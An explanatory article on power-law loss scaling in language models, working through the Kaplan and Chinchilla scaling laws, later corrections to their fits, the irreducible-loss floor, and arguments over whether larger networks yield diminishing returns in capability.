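# Power-Law Loss Scaling and Whether Larger Neural Networks Hit Diminishing Returns in Capability

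## What would it mean for larger neural networks to hit diminishing returns?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers from examples, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a network's size. The networks behind chatbots and coding assistants are language models, which learn by predicting text. Developers have made them vastly larger over the past decade because they expected larger ones to be more capable.

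Interest in the size of neural networks comes partly from a comparison with the brain. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, pass through a birth canal and run on the energy a body can spare. A network in a data centre has none of these limits, and its builders can keep adding parameters for as long as they can pay for chips and electricity. This freedom would be only a minor advantage if a network ten times larger were barely more intelligent.

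In economics, returns diminish when each extra unit of an input adds less output than the unit before it. Applying this idea to neural networks requires choosing an input and an output. The input is commonly the network's size or the computation used to train it, and the output is commonly its prediction accuracy or its capability, meaning what it can do for the people who use it. Much of the disagreement about diminishing returns comes from people choosing different inputs or outputs.

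### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model starts with random parameters. At each position in a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After many such steps, the result is a base model.

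After pretraining, models are trained further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs such as correct solutions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that models acquire knowledge during pretraining and that later training lets them access it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a network. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper to which most of this debate goes back, estimates it at about six operations per parameter for each training token. Two of the six are used to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A network of 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Training the same network on twice as much text doubles the compute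 without adding any parameters.

The standard measure of how well a model predicts is its loss, also called cross-entropy. It is calculated on text that the model did not train on, by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the text begins "She put the" and continues with four more tokens.

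| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| on | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| for | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| tea | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.295 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is why some writers call the loss "log-perplexity". The perplexity here is about 3.65, so a hypothetical model choosing among 3.65 equally likely tokens at every step would have the same loss. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8.

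Because the loss depends on the logarithm of each probability, doubling the probability of any correct word lowers the loss by the same amount. If a larger network doubles the probability of "kettle" from 0.05 to 0.10, the loss falls by 0.17, to 1.12. It falls just as much if the network instead doubles the probability of "for" from 0.25 to 0.50. The average therefore doesn't show which prediction improved, and a better guess at the decisive step of a proof counts no more than the same proportional improvement on a stock phrase.

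Loss also measures compression. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on each token is the smallest number of bits that can encode it for someone who has the same model, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the predictor and the compressor as the same thing, and regards most other AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence that comes from training it.

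Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, applied the equivalence to three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters. One of the test texts was a megabyte of news articles published a year after the models' release, so the models could not have memorised it. The compression program gzip compressed this text to 3.03 bits per byte, while the three models compressed it to 0.80, 0.66 and 0.60 respectively. These figures exclude the size of the models themselves, which for files this small is far larger than the saving.

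Loss is a limited measure of a whole AI system. Zvi Mowshowitz gives two reasons in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Loss covers only pretraining, which leaves out at least half of what makes a current system good. It also changes with the data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the total loss on a sentence is 12 bits, a tokenizer that cuts it into four tokens gives a loss of 3 bits per token, while one that cuts it into three gives 4, even though the sentence was predicted equally well. Greene's bits per byte avoid the tokenizer problem, but most published losses are per token, so comparisons between companies' figures need care.

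### Why the same curve looks straight on one chart and flat on another

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in network size, across networks from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In their fit, each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They also found power laws for the amount of data and for training compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, still ranks these regularities among the most critical empirical findings in deep learning.

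The law is L = a × N^(−α), where L is loss, N is the number of parameters, a is a constant, and the scaling exponent α determines how steeply loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − α log N. Loss plotted against size is therefore a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic, so that each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by the same factor. On ordinary axes, the same numbers form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. The table below starts from an invented loss of 3.00 and applies the factor of 0.95.

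| Parameters | Loss | Fall since the last row | Fall per added billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.000 | | |
| 2 billion | 2.850 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 4 billion | 2.708 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| 8 billion | 2.572 | 0.135 | 0.034 |
| 16 billion | 2.444 | 0.129 | 0.016 |

Wolfe points out in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that most papers on the subject use logarithmic scales. A casual reader can mistake the resulting straight line for steady progress from steady increases in resources. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that both axes of the 2020 charts are logarithmic and that the plotting software has cropped and stretched them, so loss misleadingly appears to fall to very low levels without diminishing returns.

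A loss curve that flattens towards the right-hand edge of a chart is also no evidence that a limit is near, because a power law has no special point at which it levels off. If a chart that ends at 16 billion parameters seems to show a plateau from 8 billion onwards, a chart that ends at 16 trillion will show the same plateau from 8 trillion, and the earlier plateau will be part of the steep descent. There must be a limit somewhere, since text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues accepted this, but saw no sign of the limit in their largest networks.

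"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" uses the phrase "diminishing returns" more narrowly, to describe what happens when a developer enlarges the network but keeps the data fixed, or the reverse. It estimates that a network eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty, which requires about forty times the compute. A figure for improvement "per doubling" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether parameters, data or compute doubled.

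### Four claims under one phrase

Someone who says larger networks bring diminishing returns may mean that loss falls less with each added parameter, that loss falls less with each doubling of network size, that capability rises less with each doubling, or that results have fallen below the trend of earlier models.

In every power law of this kind, loss falls less with each added parameter. In the table, the second billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.150, while the last eight billion lower it by 0.016 per billion. Greene's figures show the same pattern. On the news text, going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters saved about 0.043 bits per byte for each added billion, while going from 4 to 14 billion saved about 0.006. This is enough to argue that better prediction keeps getting more expensive. The argument that it will become unaffordable also assumes that the price of computation will not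 fall fast enough to compensate.

Developers, however, tend to grow their models by multiples, so the doubling is a more natural unit. In the table, the absolute fall in loss shrinks with each doubling, from 0.150 to 0.129, but the percentage fall is always 5 percent. Whether returns are diminishing therefore depends on which fall one measures, though even the absolute fall shrinks only mildly compared with the per-parameter figures. If part of the loss is irreducible, the percentage fall in the total shrinks too, and only the reducible part can keep falling at a constant rate. On the news text, Greene's models improved by about 0.054 bits per byte per doubling over the first interval and 0.031 over the second. On *Finnegans Wake* they improved by 0.054 and then 0.049, but three models are too few to fit a law to.

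Neither of these facts about loss settles how capability will change. Under the table's power law, each doubling removes 95 percent as much loss as the doubling before. Capability gained per doubling will hold steady if each unit of loss removed adds about 5 percent more capability than it did one doubling earlier. The gains will grow, even as the loss curve flattens, if the capability added per unit rises faster than that, and shrink if it rises more slowly or not at all.

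The main dispute is whether each doubling in size adds less capability than the last. People who argue that it does have to show this separately, because the loss curve does not establish it. Their critics usually accept the loss curve but argue that small drops in loss can bring large gains in ability. Benchmark scores that rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute would count against a fall in capability per doubling, at least on those benchmarks, though each further step would still take several times as much compute as the last. If new abilities appear suddenly at some size, no steady rate per doubling describes them. Capability also has no natural unit, so the verdict can depend on whether one counts test questions answered, errors avoided or the length of the tasks a model can finish.

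Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded a version of the capability claim in December 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said scaling was "hitting a wall" in the narrow sense that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. Clark thought the claim was false in the larger sense, because o3, a new OpenAI model, relied on techniques that also used more computation after training. His defence of scaling concerns compute in general, so someone who believes larger networks hit diminishing returns could accept all of it.

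The remaining claim is that results have become worse than the known power laws predict. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about scaling for years, thinks this is what people usually mean by "diminishing returns". *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern's 2024 note, argues that returns have diminished all along.

Gwern made the case at more length that November, in a reader's comment on the economist Scott Sumner's Econlib post *the importance of diminishing returns*. Sumner was responding to press reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had disappointed, and he compared a language model to a student of economics. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten good textbooks and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much, and probably not even twice as much. Gwern answered that researchers had measured this effect in detail and designed their models around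 it: "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." Gwern added that the same is true of computing in general, yet computers matter far more now than they did when much less computation was enough to land people on the Moon. Sumner replied that the scepticism might have been right for the wrong reason.

Gwern seems to be right about the logic. Sumner's student shows that knowledge per book falls, which nobody in the field disputed, and the example is silent on whether the next tenfold increase in reading would add less than the last one did. The news in the 2024 reports, if there was any, lay in the hint of a shortfall beyond the expected one. Gwern listed several things that could have produced such a hint:

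- The training run could have broken down for technical reasons.
- The model could have trained normally and still predicted text worse than the power law forecast.
- It could have had too little compute for a large gain to be due. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, so a model with only ten times as much would look weak while sitting exactly on the trend.
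- It could have predicted text as well as forecast while its scores on tests of reasoning stood still.
- The scores could have risen while users noticed no difference.

Only the second of these would mean that the loss curve had stopped holding. In the fourth, the curve would still hold, but lower loss would no longer bring greater capability. That is arguably worse for anyone hoping that making networks larger will make them more intelligent.

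To show that a model performs worse than the trend predicts, a critic needs a forecast made in advance and a result from a model whose size, data and compute are known. Developers rarely publish all three. The trend also applies only to one combination of data, network design and training method, and a better combination lowers the whole loss curve. A company can therefore get less than it expected from added parameters, make up the difference with cleaner data, and release a model that appears to outsiders to follow the trend.

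## How fast does loss fall as a network grows?

In the networks OpenAI trained for its 2020 study, loss fell by about 5 percent each time the parameter count doubled. Larger networks gain less from doubling. According to a formula that researchers later fitted to training runs at DeepMind, doubling a 70-billion-parameter network lowers its loss by about 0.9 percent, or by 1.7 percent if the training text doubles as well. Most of the difference comes from irreducible loss, which the 2020 equations left out and which makes up a growing share of the total as networks improve.

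### The first power laws

The subject began with a 2017 report by Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, who found that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, credit them and Kaplan's group with laying the field's foundation. Hestness's group also found that the amount of data a network needs grows faster than the network itself. Kaplan's group found that it grows more slowly, and DeepMind later found that the two should grow in proportion.

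Kaplan and colleagues used one dataset of about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Nearly all their networks were Transformers, the design behind most language models since. Their parameter counts leave out the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and this omission later caused a good deal of confusion.

The researchers ran a separate experiment for each law. For parameters, they trained networks of many sizes on all the text until further training barely helped. For data, they trained a 36-layer network on smaller and smaller samples of the text, stopping each run when loss on the test text no longer fell. For compute, they found the network size with the lowest loss for each compute budget, and this size grew with the budget.

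| What grows | Scaling exponent | Fall in loss per doubling | Fall in loss per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6.4% | 20% |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | 11% |

The 5 percent follows from the exponent, since 2^(−0.076) is 0.949. The fitted parameter law is L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, which gives a loss of 4.02 for a million parameters and 2.38 for a billion. Each row assumes that nothing else limits the network. Compute has the smallest exponent partly because, when compute increases tenfold, the network grows only about fivefold and the rest of the compute goes to training on more text.

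The arrangement of the parameters hardly affected the loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a much narrower one with 48 layers. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, was a little higher but fell in parallel as networks grew. Both results make it more likely that the law reflects network size rather than the peculiarities of one design or one website.

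Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their scaling laws must break down. Under their recommendations, most new compute goes on larger networks and little on new text, so the compute law eventually gives a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. The two curves cross at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 per token. The team conjectured that this loss might be the irreducible loss of natural language, but warned that the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Reaching it would take about 9 × 10^23 operations, which they described as many orders of magnitude away, though two years later DeepMind was training networks with nearly 6 × 10^23.

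### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave irreducible loss a term of its own. They were at DeepMind, now part of Google's AI laboratory, and trained more than 400 networks with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The formula they fitted to the results is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

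where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor of that text. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. Together the two penalties make up the reducible loss. Since the formula simply adds them, extra parameters shrink the size penalty and do nothing about the data penalty.

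The numbers that DeepMind printed for this formula were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart, taking size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its colour. The printed formula fitted these points badly. Rounding explained most of the misfit. The rest arose because the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before it reached the best answer, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. The corrected fit, which sets aside five odd runs, is

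L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the data penalty by 22 percent.

The exponent of 0.35 applies only to the part of the loss that more parameters can remove, while Kaplan's 0.076 applies to the whole loss, so the two are not directly comparable. With unlimited text, the corrected formula gives a curve with a slope on a logarithmic chart of 0.106 at 100 million parameters and 0.057 at a billion, and Kaplan's figure lies between these. Over the sizes that OpenAI tried, this gently bending curve is hard to tell apart from a straight line, and the difference shows only in much larger networks.

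### Ten times the parameters on the same text

DeepMind tested its conclusions by building Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power of 0.3478 gives about 5,915, and 482.01 divided by 5,915 is 0.0815. The same calculation for the number of training tokens gives 2085.43 / 27,737, or 0.0752. Adding these two terms to the floor of 1.8172 gives a loss of 1.974. The table repeats the calculation for larger networks.

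| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 0.0164 | 0.0752 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | Unlimited | 0 | 0.0752 | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |
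| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.0164 | 0.0139 | 1.848 |

Adding parameters without adding text soon stops lowering the loss by much. The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.045, the next lowers it by 0.020, and all further growth could lower it by only 0.016. Using a hundred times Chinchilla's compute only to add parameters would give a loss of 1.909. Using it for ten times the parameters and ten times the text would give 1.886, which is lower than a network of any size could reach on the original text.

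Growing the network and its training text together keeps lowering the loss for much longer. Reducible loss falls from 0.157 to 0.069 when both grow tenfold, and to 0.030 when they do so again, a cut of 56 percent each time. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, provided the developer divides the budget well between the two. Total loss falls more slowly because it includes a fixed floor of 1.817. That floor is 72 percent of the loss for a network of a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and 92 percent for Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor would be the more meaningful measure once the curve levels off, since even a small reduction in it might noticeably improve ability.

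The table extrapolates far beyond the data. The largest networks used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, while one row of the table has 7 trillion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or only 0.2 tokens per parameter. All five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of them had losses up to 70 percent higher than other networks with similar compute, for unknown reasons. A network with so few tokens per parameter may therefore have a higher loss than the formula predicts.

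### Chinchilla against Gopher

Developers had been enlarging networks without adding text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Within two years Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a network three times as large, Megatron-Turing NLG, on slightly less text. The last column below gives the loss that the corrected formula predicts from each network's size and amount of training text, assuming they all used DeepMind's data and tokenizer. Some did not, so the column is useful only for the pattern across networks.

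| Network | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.000 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |

On these figures, tripling the size of GPT-3 reduced loss by 0.014. Someone judging returns by parameter count in early 2022 would have had good reason to think they were running out.

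Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a large DeepMind network, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every section of a large test collection. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly against Gopher's 60.0. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 percent against 54.4 and did worse on only four. On most tests it also beat GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters as Chinchilla.

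The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm, the tokenizer and the mix of text, and because these were its only two comparable runs at that scale. Chinchilla was also more likely to have been trained on some of the test passages, since its training set was larger, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the question sets than on the prediction scores. Still, it is hard to attribute such a wide margin over a network four times larger to these differences. The result means that a disappointing large network may have been trained on too little text. It also hints that a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability, because the formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 below Gopher's.

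### Why OpenAI and DeepMind reached different answers

Kaplan and Hoffmann agreed that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but disagreed about how to divide the compute between a larger network and more text. With ten times the compute, Kaplan recommended a network about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann recommended multiplying each by about 3.2. The best network size grew as compute to the power of 0.73 in Kaplan's results and close to 0.50 in Hoffmann's.

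Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far training shifts the parameters at each step. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. OpenAI had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every network, so any loss recorded partway through a run was measured before the learning rate had finished falling. That loss is higher than a shorter run with its own complete schedule would have reached, which makes training on less text look worse than it is.

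Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that it accounts for little. They began by copying OpenAI's method, which gave them a power of about 0.84, near the 0.88 that OpenAI had found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text in each training step). They then removed one problem at a time:

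- OpenAI had ignored the compute used by the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small network. Counting it brought the power down to 0.71.
- Training starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises. OpenAI's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the network, so the smallest networks reached their ideal stopping point before the warm-up was over. Shortening it brought the power to 0.60.
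- Matching the decline of the learning rate to each run, as Hoffmann had proposed, moved it only to 0.57.
- Choosing the batch size and other training settings separately for each network size gave 0.50, even with no decline in the learning rate at all.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mainly by calculation. They used DeepMind's formula to simulate 20 networks of the sizes OpenAI had tried, leaving out the embedding parameters as OpenAI had done. The simulated networks gave a power close to 0.73. The two explanations overlap, but Pearce and Song explain OpenAI's adjusted figure, while Porian and colleagues mainly explain the unadjusted one. In both, the discrepancy comes from small networks, where the embedding and the last layer make up a large part of the network.

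Porian's corrections also change the loss curve, because better settings lowered the loss of small networks considerably but that of large ones only slightly. Poor settings for small networks therefore make the curve look steeper than it is and exaggerate the benefit of size. With good settings, a power law that levels off towards a floor fitted the losses fairly well, which independently supports the shape of Hoffmann's formula.

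### How well anyone knows the floor

The floor determines how much further the loss can fall. Researchers have to infer it from how the loss curve bends, using networks whose loss is still well above the floor.

DeepMind's original fit put E at 1.69, and the corrected fit puts it at 1.82. Including the five odd runs raises it to 1.89. Chinchilla's reducible loss, which is how much further its loss could fall, is 0.23 under the original fit, 0.16 under the corrected one and 0.12 with the odd runs included. The same experiments therefore give estimates of reducible loss that differ by nearly a factor of two.

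The fitted values also depend on how researchers count parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the formula after adding a constant to every network's parameter count or subtracting one, which roughly mimics including or ignoring the embedding. With constants of up to about 40 million, E ranged from 1.57 to 1.90 and the exponent for size from 0.20 to 0.48. The two rose together because, over a limited range, a steep fall towards a high floor looks much like a slow fall towards a low one. DeepMind's paper is unclear about how DeepMind counted parameters, and three readings of it differ by up to 15 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues' main conclusion was that all three still support the rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute.

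This rule is less secure if the formula itself has the wrong shape. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared it with hundreds of training runs and found that it errs by several percent where a network has far too much or far too little text for its size. The reason is the addition. In Hoffmann's formula, going from 70 to 700 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.045 whether the network reads 1.4 trillion tokens or 14 trillion. In the actual runs, extra parameters helped more when there was more text. Videau's group, at Meta, kept both penalties but raised their sum to a power k before adding the floor:

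L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is Hoffmann's formula when k is 1, but when k is below 1, network size and training text reinforce each other. In forecasts of runs larger than any used for fitting, the new formula reduced the average error from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent on the researchers' own set of networks. On another group's runs, the error fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent, so the advantage may not be as general as the first result suggests. For the largest training budgets, the two formulas give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100.

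Even if everyone agreed on the shape of the loss curve, fits to the same training runs could still give very different forecasts, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits*. They applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, including the reconstruction of DeepMind's, and then searched for other values of the curve's five constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute budget in the data, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of the spread arose because the fitting programs stopped before finding the best fit, but better programs would not remove all of it. On artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible match still differed by a factor of 75.

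These factors matter less for forecasting loss than they seem to, because on a curve this flat a small disagreement about loss becomes a large one about compute. At Chinchilla's position on the corrected curve, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes about 45 percent more compute, and 0.01 is roughly the precision with which Besiroglu's group could read DeepMind's chart. A company can therefore predict its next network's loss fairly well and still badly misjudge how much compute it needs to reach a particular loss.

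Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the power law extends down to networks of 4 million parameters, but only when researchers search hard for good training settings. With 4 combinations of settings per network size, no law was visible. With 64 it appeared, though imprecisely, and with 256 it became accurate. An irregularity in the curve for small networks may therefore be due only to poor tuning. Larger networks were easier to tune. About 28 percent of the combinations came close to the best result at 134 million parameters, compared with 8 percent at 4 million. Even with a thorough search, Lourie and colleagues caution against extrapolating to much larger networks, because small errors compound.

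### Where the exponent comes from

No accepted theory explains why loss follows a power law or why the exponent has the value it does. One family of explanations ties the exponent to the number of dimensions in the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which inputs vary. Suppose a network learns by dividing the space of possible inputs into small regions and making one prediction for each, and that more parameters allow more regions. Halving the width of each region takes four times as many regions if the data has two dimensions, and 1,024 times as many if it has ten. The error therefore falls more slowly when the data has more dimensions, and the exponent is inversely proportional to their number. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a very rough version of this idea, taken from older statistical models, in which the exponent is one divided by the number of relevant features. Taken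 literally, their exponent of 0.076 would mean language has about 13 relevant features, while the corrected DeepMind fit would mean it has about 3. The idea can explain why exponents are small, but researchers can't test it closely while the exponent depends so much on where they put the floor.

Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* derives the exponent from the geometry inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers whose length is the network's width. The model represents far more features of the text than the list has entries, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause interference, which adds to the loss. For random directions, the average squared overlap is one divided by the width, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss. Another part falls in inverse proportion to the number of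 layers, because the layers act like repeated estimates whose errors average out. In a Transformer, the parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width. If both grow at the same rate, doubling them makes the network eight times larger and halves both parts of the loss, which corresponds to an exponent of one third. The original and corrected DeepMind fits have similar exponents, 0.34 and 0.35, but the wide range of exponents in Schaeffer's tests makes this match weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Another theory, which derives the power law from many separate skills, is more relevant to how a drop in loss affects capability.

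## What is the case that each increase in size buys less intelligence?

The pessimistic case starts from the small exponents of the loss curves. If loss falls very slowly as compute grows, and a model's ability follows its loss, then each gain in ability requires far more compute than the one before, and eventually the next gain is too expensive for anyone to afford. The strongest versions of the argument concern training compute, not parameters alone. Enlarging a network on a fixed amount of text gives poor returns, which developers can improve by adding text, but the returns on compute remain poor even when they increase text and parameters together.

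### A million times the compute

Toby Ord asked in his January 2025 essay for Forethought how much compute it takes to halve the loss. He used the power law from OpenAI's 2020 study, in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. For the loss to halve, C^0.05 has to double, so compute has to grow by a factor of

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 = 1,048,576

OpenAI's chart shows one such halving, from a loss of 6 to a loss of 3, over a millionfold range of compute. At constant prices, a developer that spent $100 million on a training run would need about $100 trillion, close to what the world economy produces in a year, to halve its loss.

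Ord compares this with the problems computer scientists tend to call tractable, where the resources needed grow as some power of the result. In practice that power is rarely above 3, but here compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy means one divided by the loss. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the field has halved the loss once, using a million times the compute, that a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and that a third would probably mean "game over".

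On this view, the progress of the past few years came from more spending rather than efficient scaling. Training compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Under the 2020 law, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19 percent. Users noticed a large improvement each time, but Ord remarks that people in any other field would expect one from 70 times the resources, and would normally take needing that much more as proof that things were going badly. Better algorithms don't change his verdict, because they reduce the compute needed to reach each level of loss without making the curve steeper.

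Ord claims that AI has improved impressively per year but poorly per unit of resources. He does not conclude that building larger models was a mistake, because companies had room to increase their spending thousands of times over, and the reward might be machines that could replace more than half of all human labour. He also allows that financial returns may rise much faster than technical measures of quality.

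### A comparison with scientific computing

Coveney and Succi (2025), two specialists in computer simulation, reach a harsher verdict in *The wall confronting large language models*. They treat loss as a kind of numerical error. The error in a simulation of a physical system also tends to fall as a power law in the resources used, and scientists judge a simulation method by its exponent. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging many random samples, have an exponent of 0.5. Scientists consider that slow, but accept it because other methods fail on problems with very many variables. The table shows what different exponents mean in practice.

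| Method | Exponent | Resources needed to halve the error | Resources needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical grid method | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language model, most favourable exponent | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Language model, training compute | 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |

Coveney and Succi reserve the word "wall" for an exponent that turns negative, so that extra resources make the results worse. Language models have not reached that point, and Coveney and Succi consider the debate over whether they will to be marginal. They think an exponent of 0.1 is already too small to be sustainable, above all for scientific work, which needs much lower error rates than a chatbot does. They grant that the exponent is remarkable in one respect, since a grid method would need an order of accuracy of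 about 100 to match it on a text of a hundred words, and the typical order is 2.

Coveney and Succi trace the small exponents to the way networks learn. A network turns random variation with few extreme values into variation with many. This helps it represent complicated patterns, but averaging out the extreme values takes far more data. Larger datasets also contain more accidental correlations, whatever the data describe. They call the tension between learning and accuracy a likely mechanism, and admit that their analysis is too general to make many numerical predictions.

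They also concede that loss is only a "pseudo-metric" of quality. A slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm, pushing the loss too low can make a model worse, and a falling loss does not necessarily mean success. This concession weakens their case more than they acknowledge, because it means that a slowly falling loss does not prove that a model is improving slowly.

Critics objected that nobody trains a language model to bring its loss to zero. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, give two answers. First, they argue that any sound numerical method should converge on the right result as its resources grow, and that a field becomes less reliable as a science if it gives up this requirement. Second, they accept that some loss above zero may be good enough, but reply that the exponent still determines how fast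 a developer gets there. With an exponent of 0.1, each halving of the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. The second answer is much better, though it matters only if "good enough" is far below the losses models already have.

Succi and colleagues also argue that the exponents should stay small, using Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan's version of the idea that the exponent shrinks as the data gain dimensions. If the network divides d-dimensional data into N regions and fits a sloping plane in each, the width of a region is N^(−1/d). The plane's error grows as the square of that width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d). Any dataset with more than 40 dimensions then has an exponent below 0.1, and the roughly 100 dimensions that Succi and colleagues assume for language models give 0.04. Jagged data would make the exponent even smaller. By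 the same formula, however, DeepMind's exponent of about 0.35 implies only about 11 dimensions.

### The wrong thing to halve

DeepMind's exponent is larger because it describes only the reducible loss. The main weakness of the million-times figure is that it includes the irreducible loss too. Chinchilla's loss on the corrected curve is 1.974 and the estimated floor is 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve the loss to 0.987. Failing to halve it would not count against a model's intelligence, because the floor consists of things nobody could predict from the preceding text, such as a stranger's first name.

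A fairer target is the reducible loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, three researchers at MIT whose argument comes next, use a version of DeepMind's curve in which well-spent compute gives

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Halving the reducible part of the loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 88, times the compute. The corrected fit gives about 49 times. Both figures are far below a million and close to the 70-fold step between GPT generations, so each generation would have removed roughly half of the remaining gap between the model's predictions and the best possible ones.

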